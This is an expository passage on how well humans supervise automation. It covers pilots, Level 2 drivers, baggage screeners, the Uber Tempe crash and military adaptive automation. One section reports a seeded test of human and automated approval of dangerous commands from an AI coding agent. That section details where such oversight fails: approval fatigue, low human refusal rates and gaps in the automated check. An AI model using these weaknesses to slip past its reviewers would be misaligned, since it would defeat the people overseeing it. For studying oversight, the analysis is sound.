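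One problem involved the autopilot's vertical navigation modes. In VNAV PTH, the aircraft starts its descent automatically at the planned point, while in VNAV ALT it stays at its current altitude. The researchers had the aircraft cruise in VNAV ALT, so it would fly past that point unless the pilot changed the mode. The pilot's main display showed the correct mode, and the pilot had only to read it and conclude that the aircraft would not descend by itself.

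Four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label but left the mode as it was, according to Mumaw and Billman. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

A monitor that warned pilots who had not looked at the label could have helped at most seven of those 16. Looking was also a poor predictor of success. Even if all four pilots who responded correctly had looked at the label, they would make up only 31 percent of the 13 who looked.

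It is less clear which assumption failed. Mumaw and Billman leave open whether a pilot looked at the letters without reading them, or read "VNAV ALT" without knowing what it implied. Sarter and her colleagues concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding and displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe both contributed. They also found that pilots watched basic information such as altitude and speed far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do.

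*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes a similar failure in an earlier simulator experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches with the autopilot holding a set angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered a different mode, which made the aircraft descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well below its intended path. This supports the view that mode errors are hard to catch, but without gaze data it can't show whether the pilots had looked at the relevant display.

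Drivers do not have to interpret anything as obscure as VNAV ALT, and a car drifting across a line is easier to recognise than a wrong abbreviation. But drivers get far less training than airline pilots. A driver can likewise see a small icon change colour when the steering assistance switches off and not realise that nobody is steering.

### From understanding to action

Trent Victor, who proposed the two limits for percent road centre, later led a test of whether drivers who watch the road will avoid an obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars, reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation or as test drivers. Each sat in a Volvo XC90 that drove itself around a Swedish test track behind another car, usually at 70 kilometres per hour. The automation worked almost perfectly, but the researchers told the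 drivers to supervise it and said they could steer or brake at any time.

After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching it. In the second and third experiments, the Volvo did not brake or steer away, so the driver had to act.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
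|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short and general | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty | To watch the road | 5 crashed |
| 3, first half | 30 | A 30-minute lesson with videos of situations the car could not handle | To watch the road | 7 crashed |
| 3, second half | 30 | The same lesson | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 crashed |

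Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle.

The reminders worked as intended. In the second experiment, a researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a message when the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or spent most of a 12-second period looking elsewhere. No driver in that experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the two experiments with reminders looked at the road ahead 93 percent of the time on average, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. Drivers who got reminders also received more detailed instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

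Yet of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake by itself, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle. The paper describes all 21 as having their eyes on it, but six glanced away at some point in the last five seconds. Those six were 38 percent of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment. The other 15, or 20 percent of the 76, watched the road throughout those five seconds, including all five who crashed in the second experiment.

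Holding the wheel did not help. Nine drivers crashed in the group that received hands-on-wheel reminders, and seven of them had their hands on the wheel. This group had slightly more crashes than the group without those reminders, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realized too late that they needed to act. At 70 kilometres per hour, a car travels 58 metres in three seconds. It needs 24 metres to stop under hard braking (8 metres per second squared), so a driver who sees an obstacle 58 metres ahead must start to brake within about 1.8 seconds. Waiting one or two seconds to see whether the car will brake uses up most or all of that time.

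Some drivers still failed to intervene after experiencing the car's faults. Halfway through the second experiment, the Volvo drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

Inattention may still explain some of the crashes. The obstacle was briefly visible from a curve 14 seconds earlier, and ten of the drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it then. All ten had been looking at the road ahead, so their failure to notice it resembles inattentional blindness. But the obstacle was more than 200 metres away, and they may have looked at the road ahead without looking directly at it. Victor and colleagues think it more likely that drivers paid attention but wrongly predicted what the car would do.

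The test was also artificial. The drivers had two researchers in the car and no other traffic around them, and some thought that hitting the target would be harmless. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others, but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour. The car always braked in the first experiment, so no group without reminders could have crashed. The reminders may therefore have prevented some crashes, though not all.

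Expectation can also help drivers. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would fail. They changed where they looked as a predictable failure approached, and took over sooner than when a failure came without visible signs. Victor's drivers were also trained, most of them between one day and two weeks beforehand, but their lesson covered a long list of limitations. The car then drove flawlessly for half an hour, which gave them reason to think it could cope. Training probably works better when drivers can see a specific sign that the car is about to fail.

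### Can gaze reveal trust?

If misplaced trust causes crashes among drivers who are watching the road, a monitor that could detect trust would be valuable. One candidate is gaze transition entropy, which measures how unpredictably the eyes move between areas such as displays. It is usually calculated as

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of eye movements that start from area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a movement from area i ends at area j. An operator who always checks four displays in the same order has an entropy of zero. If the next display is equally likely to be any of the other three, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

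Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed data from people doing several simulated cockpit tasks at once with the help of automation. People whose trust rested on how well the automation performed tended to move their eyes more randomly. Trust based on how the automation works or what it is for showed no such relationship. The correlation comes from one laboratory task and is far from enough to identify a particular driver who expects too much of a car. Eye movements also become less predictable for other reasons, such as a change in the traffic.

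*System and method for detecting and/or preventing automation expectation mismatch in vehicle* (2020), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, describes a method for evaluating the risk that a driver expects more of the automation than it can do. The application is evidence that somebody considers the problem worth solving, but it does not show that the method works.

### What to measure besides gaze

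Mumaw and Billman want evaluators to keep using eye tracking but combine it with measures of what happens after a person looks. They propose six such measures, each with a drawback.

| Measure | What it can establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | The pilot responded correctly to a change | Something has to happen that requires a response |
| The aircraft's performance | The response had the right effect, even where several responses were acceptable | The flight may turn out well by luck |
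| Spoken reports | What the pilot has noticed | Talking adds to the pilot's work |
| Questions during the task | What the pilot knows at that moment | Pilots may start to monitor for the sake of the questions |
| Questions afterwards | What the pilot remembers noticing | Pilots forget |
| Tests of knowledge | Whether the pilot knows what an indication means | Pilots may not apply what they know |

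They suggest that control actions may be the "gold standard", because a pilot who makes the right correction has probably noticed and understood the problem. The other measures help explain a failure. Suppose a pilot looks at the mode label "VNAV ALT" and does nothing. If the pilot later explains correctly what the mode does, they probably did not take in the label during the flight. If they explain it wrongly, the remedy is better training or a clearer display.

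Spoken reports are harder to obtain than one might expect. Airlines told a working group that calling out every change of autopilot mode was a burden and that busy crews missed callouts, according to *ACT ARC Rec 16-3* (2016), a set of recommendations to the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Pilots have a colleague to report to, but a lone driver does not, and a car could hardly ask one to announce every change in the traffic. Most of these measures therefore suit a simulator better than an ordinary drive.

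### What gaze can establish

Gaze remains useful because a designer can learn much more from a driver looking away than from one looking at the road. The table illustrates this with the 60 drivers in the third Volvo experiment, grouped by whether they glanced away in the last five seconds before the obstacle. The numbers are calculated from the percentages that Victor and colleagues report.

| Gaze in the last five seconds | Crashed | Avoided the obstacle | Share who crashed |
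|---|---|---|---|
| Glanced away at least once | 6 | 3 | 67 percent |
| Watched the road throughout | 10 | 41 | 20 percent |

Of these drivers, 27 percent crashed. The rate was 67 percent among those who glanced away, but still 20 percent among those who watched the road. A monitor that detected glances away in those five seconds would have missed ten of the 16 drivers who crashed. The exact figures are unreliable, since only nine people glanced away, and drivers who trusted the car may have been more likely both to look away and to wait for it to brake.

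A driver who has not looked at a hazard can seldom respond to it, but one who has looked may still fail at any later step. Peripheral vision is a partial exception. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can pick up changes in speed or altitude without looking directly at the display, and a driver glancing at a mirror may likewise notice brake lights ahead.

The time since the operator last looked also matters more than the total time spent looking. A pilot who spends 5 percent of a ten-minute approach looking at the airspeed has looked at it for 30 seconds. That could be 30 one-second glances spread across the approach, or one long look followed by more than nine minutes in which the speed could fall unnoticed. Mumaw and Billman therefore list the time between looks at an instrument as a separate measure, and connect long gaps with accidents such as the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951,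 whose crew did not notice that they were losing speed.

One design relies only on the stronger kind of evidence, which is a driver looking away from the road. In a simulator study with 91 participants, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology investigated cars that a person drives and a computer takes over if an eye tracker detects distraction. Because the driver is already steering, the design does not depend on someone who is watching the road to correct the automation. A system that relied on gaze alone would still not help a driver who stares ahead while daydreaming.

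## Measuring the operator's performance and the machine's together

Eye tracking is useful but too limited to be the only way of evaluating an operator, as Mumaw and Billman argue. What matters for safety is how many errors get past both the machine and the person supervising it. The rate per decision is

uncaught errors = e × (1 − c)

where e is the machine's error rate and c is the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the operator detects and corrects in time.

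Suppose a machine makes one error in every 1,000 decisions and the operator catches 34 percent of them, so 0.66 errors per 1,000 decisions get through. Engineers then reduce the machine's errors to 0.75 per 1,000, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only 10 percent. Now 0.675 errors per 1,000 get through (0.75 × 0.9), slightly more than before, although a test of the machine alone would show a 25 percent improvement.

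In this example the share of errors that the operator misses rose from 66 to 90 percent, so the machine would have had to make about 27 percent fewer errors for the pair to perform as well as before. At worst the operator catches no errors, so a machine that made fewer than 0.66 errors per 1,000 decisions would beat the original pair even with nobody watching. This threshold is much harder to reach when operators start out good. If they initially catch 99 percent of errors, the machine must become 100 times as reliable to match the original pair on its own.

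Developers of self-driving cars face this problem when they test prototypes on public roads with a supervising driver. Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats car and driver as one system. Part of that system's failure rate is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the driver doesn't deal with. Koopman (2019) calls the dangerous middle stage of development the "valley of degraded supervision", when the car still fails too often to be safe alone but too rarely to keep its driver effective. The invented figures below show how such a valley could arise.

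| Stage | Errors per 1,000 km | Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 100 | 99 percent | 1.0 |
| Later prototype | 10 | 80 percent | 2.0 |
| Nearly finished car | 0.5 | 20 percent | 0.4 |

The catch rate can also fall without any change in the operator. Suppose half of a machine's errors are obvious and the operator catches 60 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and the operator catches 8 percent. The overall catch rate is again 34 percent. If engineers eliminate all the obvious errors, the catch rate drops to 8 percent, even though uncaught errors fall from 0.66 to 0.46 per 1,000 decisions. A low catch rate therefore does not prove that the operator is careless, and a rate measured on obvious errors is a poor guide to how many subtle ones the operator will catch.

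Operators also add errors by overriding the machine when it is right. If f is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override, then

total errors = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Consider a machine that makes one error per 1,000 decisions, and an operator who catches 34 percent of those errors but wrongly overrides 0.1 percent of the machine's correct decisions (f). Together they make 0.66 + 1.0, or about 1.7 errors per 1,000, compared with one for the machine alone. How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Braking for no reason is usually less harmful than failing to brake for a pedestrian.

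### How often people catch a rare failure

For *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Sibley, Devlin and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory and partner universities had 73 people supervise automation for 40 minutes while it searched three sensor feeds. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Thirty-four percent of the participants caught the miss, and 67 percent caught the false alarm.

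The difference makes sense because a false alarm draws the operator's attention to the place where the machine is wrong, while the operator will notice a miss only if they are already checking the right feed. The driver of a Level 2 car is in the same position when the car fails to detect a stopped lorry.

The 34 percent is the share of people, 25 of 73, who caught the single miss they each faced, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 46 percent. It does not show that one operator would catch 34 percent of a long series of errors. Every participant may have had roughly a one-in-three chance, or a third may have been good at the task and the rest unable to do it. If each faced ten misses, about 2 percent of people would catch none in the first case, and two-thirds would catch none in the second. An employer could address the second case by testing and selecting operators,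 but that would achieve little in the first.

Participants who missed the automation's mistakes trusted it more afterwards, and those who noticed them trusted it less. Both reactions were reasonable given what each person had seen, since a machine seems perfect to someone who doesn't notice its errors. But this meant that the participants who most needed to check more carefully were also less likely to realize it.

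The eye-tracking results are suggestive. Participants who detected the failures looked at the centre feed more often and for longer at a time. Those who caught the false alarm also scanned in a more complex pattern from one minute before it began to one minute after. But they may have scanned this way because they had already noticed something odd. Sibley and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of the operator in real time and adapting the assistance to the individual. Their results support this as a research aim more than as a tested method.

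The experiment did not test whether the same people would have caught more failures if the automation had failed more often, but an earlier one by much of the same group did vary reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when the workload was high. The reliability of the display hardly affected how well they detected failures.

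Taken alone, that result is evidence against the idea that people supervise better machines less well. If people catch the same share of errors, cutting the error rate from 30 to 5 percent also cuts uncaught errors to a sixth. However, each participant watched all three displays at once and divided their attention about equally between them. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust such a group of displays as a single system. The study therefore shows that people did not adjust to the reliability of each display, but it does not show what they would do if the whole system improved. Other research does find that people detect failures less well when failures are rarer, but no experiment here has tested the drop to 10 percent assumed in the opening example.

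### Seeded test cases in airport baggage screening

A reliable machine makes too few errors to measure an operator's catch rate quickly. At one error per 1,000 decisions, an operator encounters about 50 errors in 50,000 decisions, and somebody else has to find the ones the operator missed. An organisation can avoid both problems with seeded test cases, which are known errors or targets it inserts into normal work to see whether the operator catches them.

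Airports have tested their baggage screeners during normal work for years. Screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags, and almost never see a real bomb. Software therefore projects a recorded image of a prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects something, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records each projected item as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is the screener's hit rate. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results.

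The best evidence on whether this measure works is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

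Screeners who did better on the projected items also did better in the covert tests. When one screener's hit rate was a standard deviation higher than another's, their odds of passing a covert test were a little under 50 percent higher. An average screener would pass 79 percent of covert tests, and one whose hit rate was a standard deviation above average would pass roughly 85 percent. The hit rate therefore separates better screeners from worse ones, though not sharply.

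The hit rate on projected items also overstates how many real threats screeners would find, because they detected a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones. Some projected items are too easy. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. The system did not record false alarms in a usable form either. A screener could raise their hit rate by pressing the button more often, and no one could tell from the hit rate alone whether they had become better at spotting weapons or just more suspicious.

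Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to overlook targets when targets are rare, and this airport added fictional items to about 2.9 percent of bags. Screeners got used to finding something several times an hour and receiving immediate feedback. Airports want this effect because it should keep staff alert for real targets. But a hit rate measured with seeding does not show how well the same people would do without it. A company that seeded errors for a one-month trial would probably overestimate its operators' performance for the rest of the year.

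If every threat a screener has seen turned out to be fictional, the screener may also learn to assume that a bag is harmless whenever the system reports no projected image. Buser and colleagues therefore advise keeping covert tests, which remind screeners that a real item may come through.

Seeded items can also show how performance changes during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which working screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by only 2 percent at first, then more steeply. The study is one of the few to measure the vigilance decrement in people doing their actual job.

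Whether other industries can copy the airports depends on the harm done when an operator misses a seeded error. Missing a fictional gun in an airport scan harms nobody, because the bag doesn't contain that gun. A carmaker can make a car drift out of its lane on a test track but should not do so in traffic. False targets in a live military operation are even more dangerous.

### How many seeded errors it takes

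A catch rate based on a few dozen cases is imprecise. If an operator catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. The operator may be missing anywhere from a ninth to a third of the errors. If the machine makes one error per 1,000 decisions, that range corresponds to about 0.11 to 0.33 uncaught errors per 1,000 decisions.

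To narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side, the organisation would need roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 seeded errors.

At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, a screener would encounter 50 fictional items in about 1,700 bags and 246 in about 8,500. A busy screener can check that many bags, but an operator who makes ten important decisions a day would take years to make 8,500.

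Comparing operators with one another raises a related difficulty, because part of the difference between two scores is luck. Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It grows with the length of the test. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula, known as the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 projected items per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, which required 159 items. A reliability of 0.9 required 357 items, slightly more than the 345 that the average screener saw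 in six months.

By the last half-year, the same three levels required 189, 324 and 728 items. The average hit rate had risen, so most screeners scored near the maximum and their results were too similar to distinguish between them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

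### Override rates, agreement and decision times

Many organisations already record how often operators override the machine, how often they agree with it and how long they take to decide. These figures cost almost nothing to collect, but they can be badly misleading. The table compares three invented operators who each review 10,000 decisions, ten of which the machine got wrong.

| | Careful operator | Operator who approves everything | Nervous operator |
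|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct decisions overridden | 2 | 0 | 97 |
| Override rate | 0.1 percent | 0 percent | 1 percent |
| Agreement with the machine | 99.9 percent | 100 percent | 99 percent |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 4 | 10 | 104 |

To interpret an operator's override rate, the organisation has to find out afterwards whether the operator or the machine was right. A manager who took a high rate as a sign of vigilance would choose the nervous operator, who makes the outcome ten times worse than no supervision, and one who rewarded agreement would choose the operator who approves everything. The careful operator's override rate equals the machine's error rate, but that doesn't show that the overrides were correct, because someone who overrode ten correct decisions at random would have the same rate.

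Agreement between operator and machine is more informative if operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because operators who see the machine's answer first may simply accept it. However, they must then do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the benefit of automation, so this is practical only for a sample of cases.

Decision time can show that an operator did not review a request properly, since nobody can read a 200-word order in half a second. But an expert may recognise a familiar, harmless request in a second, and an operator who takes five minutes may have spent four and a half of them on the telephone. Disabling the approval button for a minimum time would lengthen decisions without making anyone read the request.

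### Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps by themselves. The AI company Anthropic makes one called Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

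According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. This suggests that users review plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach. The 97 percent approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would have approved them too. The rate also excludes requests that users had chosen not to see. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

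Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a seeded test. It paid 1,053 testers to do programming work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. This resembles a vigilance decrement, but it may also be that testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

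An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic used these results to justify making the check the default in place of human approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than programmers who were. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the 13.6 percent is a share of people, like the 34 percent in the naval experiment. Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this study, a figure the formula for total errors requires.

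The results nonetheless provide a rare measure of how much human review would add to an automated check. Humans refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, or 5 percent. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Humans caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, but the 5 percent rate is the one that matters for an operator who backs up a machine, because it covers only the commands the machine missed.

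### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car while a camera filmed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the operator and the car each did.

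The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait a second at this point, without alerting the operator, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

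Uber was relying on the operator to catch such errors. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards that spot. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

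A fairly crude monitor would have detected this behaviour. The longest of the 23 glances lasted 6.9 seconds, so a monitor using the five-second limit in Regulation 171 would have issued a warning during those last minutes. It would have helped little with the final glance, because the warning would have come at about the moment she looked up anyway. A warning would have been more useful on the first lap of the same route, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

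Uber had footage that could have revealed such habits, but supervisors rarely checked it, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company kept records only of checks that revealed a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was among the operators it checked.

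The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had never received a reprimand. Uber gave her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria measured whether she was watching the road or would catch an error.

Uber's records of interventions would not have exposed the problem either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that it was handing back control, and she took over within three seconds. She then logged the event on the car's tablet, as Uber had trained her to. Such a log shows how operators respond to failures that they or the car detects, but an error missed by both is not recorded unless it ends in a crash.

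The company had also removed other chances to catch an error. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and slowed the car to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

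The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation may be too general for someone who put on a television show before the drive began, but it would also be wrong to treat her as an exception, because Uber's few checks had already found 18 others using phones.

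### Supervising test drivers

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring only began to address the weaknesses in oversight.

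In November 2019, NTSB recommended making operator monitoring part of the permission to test automated vehicles. It asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company that tests them on public roads, and to assess whether the company's plans include adequate monitoring of the operator's engagement. It asked Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they will manage inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before the state issues a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The recommendations do not specify how long operators may look away or what share of errors they must catch.

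*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* says a company should have to show that the supervisor is alert and able to respond in time, that the supervisor deals adequately with the car's failures, and that a human can realistically supervise the pattern of those failures. A camera and limits on working hours provide evidence of alertness. To test how supervisors handle failures, a company could trigger known faults on a closed track, preferably after a long uneventful drive. Uber's trainees had practised with motorised dummies on such a track, but people in training expect something to happen.

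A company needs data from the car to know how often it fails, how much time each failure leaves the driver and whether the car gives any warning. Koopman suggests that a car that detects most of its own failures and prompts the driver to take over might be safer to supervise. The operator in Tempe responded within three seconds when the car prompted her, so an alert when the car first failed to keep track of what its sensors detected might have made her look up in time. Uber's designers would have had to accept more false alarms.

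## Operator monitoring in military research and service

Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when a test driver looked away from the road, but it did not change how much of the driving the car did. Most military programmes instead measured operators so that the machine could take on more of the work when the operator had too much to do and hand some back when the operator had too little.

Military researchers worried mainly about overload. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Studies of air traffic control found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft, although the limit depends on the task and how much of it is automated. Reminding these operators to pay attention would not have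 helped, because they were already attending to as much as they could.

### Adaptive automation and its triggers

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work while the system runs. Suppose one person supervises several drones on a bombing mission. The flight to the target is quiet and the attack is busy, so the computer might leave route planning to the operator on the way and take it over during the attack. Designers must decide what triggers the change, and whether the computer or the operator makes it. Cummings and colleagues discuss four kinds of trigger.

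| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The computer does more once the attack begins, or hands over a task for part of every hour to keep the operator alert | Designers must foresee the event, and some operators need less help than others |
| A model of the operator | Software predicts workload from the tasks in progress | Good models are expensive and hard to build |
| Performance | The computer does more when the operator's reactions slow down | The measure usually suits only one task and may arrive too seldom |
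| Body signals | Brain activity, heart rate or pupil size suggests overload | The signals are noisy and vary greatly between people |

Body signals are attractive because sensors can record them continuously during any task. One of the most studied is the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG can reveal broad changes in arousal, but it does not distinguish well between kinds of mental effort. Eye measurements have problems too, because pupils widen when people think hard but also respond to light.

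Researchers get better results by combining signals. In 2003 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory trained neural networks on 43 bodily measures, and the networks classified the operator's state correctly more than 85 percent of the time.

That accuracy is less useful than it seems if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and the software is right 85 percent of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. Only 23 percent of its overload signals would be correct (0.0425 ÷ (0.0425 + 0.1425), the same formula used for alerts in a car). A false overload signal takes a task away from an operator who was coping with it, which is more disruptive than the brief annoyance of a false alert in a car.

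*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments at the US Naval Postgraduate School, each with 40 people doing several tasks at once. Their workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. An adaptive system that switches too often could therefore add to the workload it is supposed to reduce. Designers can make switching rarer by having the computer keep a task until workload falls well below the level that triggered its help, but the operator then spends longer with less to do.

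### Three decades of programmes

In the late 1990s, researchers at the British defence laboratory that later became QinetiQ began work on the Cognitive Cockpit, an early attempt to build the whole system. Its Cognition Monitor was meant to estimate a pilot's mental state from body signals and to infer what the pilot was attending to and intended to do. A second program used these estimates to decide which tasks the computer should take over. Cummings and colleagues judged in the mid-2000s that laboratory results were promising but the technology was not ready for operational use.

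The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pursued the same idea on a larger scale in its Augmented Cognition programme, which began in the early 2000s. It first tested whether the sensors worked in a joint experiment, which Mark St. John and colleagues reported in 2004. Participants identified aircraft approaching a simulated warship while researchers tried out 20 measures, including brain activity, pupil size, posture and pressure on the computer mouse. Eleven of the measures detected changes in mental activity during the task, but a measure that responds to workload in a controlled task may still be too unreliable for deciding when a computer should take over.

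DARPA then paid teams to build systems that acted on the measurements. One team, which included the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, tested its system in real traffic on public roads. Jens Kohlmorgen and colleagues reported in 2007 that their system used EEG, recorded through electrodes on the driver's head, to detect high workload and then suspended a secondary task. This improved performance for the drivers whose workload the system could detect well, but its accuracy varied greatly between drivers. Carmakers later adopted cameras instead.

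NATO researchers used the term operator functional state for a person's momentary capacity to do a task, including the effort it takes to keep performance up. Two operators may both catch every error while one is close to exhaustion. A performance test would not distinguish between them, which is the best argument for taking physiological measurements as well. In 2004, a NATO group published *Operator Functional State Assessment*, a review of the available methods. The review gave researchers a common framework but did not test equipment for use in service.

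Some of the strongest evidence that the approach can work comes from a simulator experiment that Wilson and Russell published in 2007. Participants supervised drones while a neural network monitored their body signals and gave them help when it detected high workload. They performed better than without help, and also better than when the help came at random times, which indicates that the timing contributed too. Help worked better when the researchers set the difficult level of the task for each person than when they used a group average, so a practical system would probably need calibration for every operator.

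By 2013 the Air Force laboratory was calling its approach "sense, assess, augment". Sensors measure the operator, and software estimates whether performance is at risk. The system may then change the machine's share of the work or act on the operator directly. For example, researchers at the laboratory have tested whether a weak electric current through the scalp helps people stay vigilant. The phrase describes a research programme and is not evidence that aircrews have such equipment.

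The title of a later NATO group, HFM-297, was *Assessment of Augmentation Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which indicates that its task was to assess technologies rather than supply them to units. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes French research with the same aim as the Cognitive Cockpit. The research combines body signals with behaviour to estimate workload in a simulated surveillance task, and adapts the machine's help accordingly. One strand treats the machine as a coach that monitors a team's conversation, and applies the method to the dialogue between two fighter pilots.

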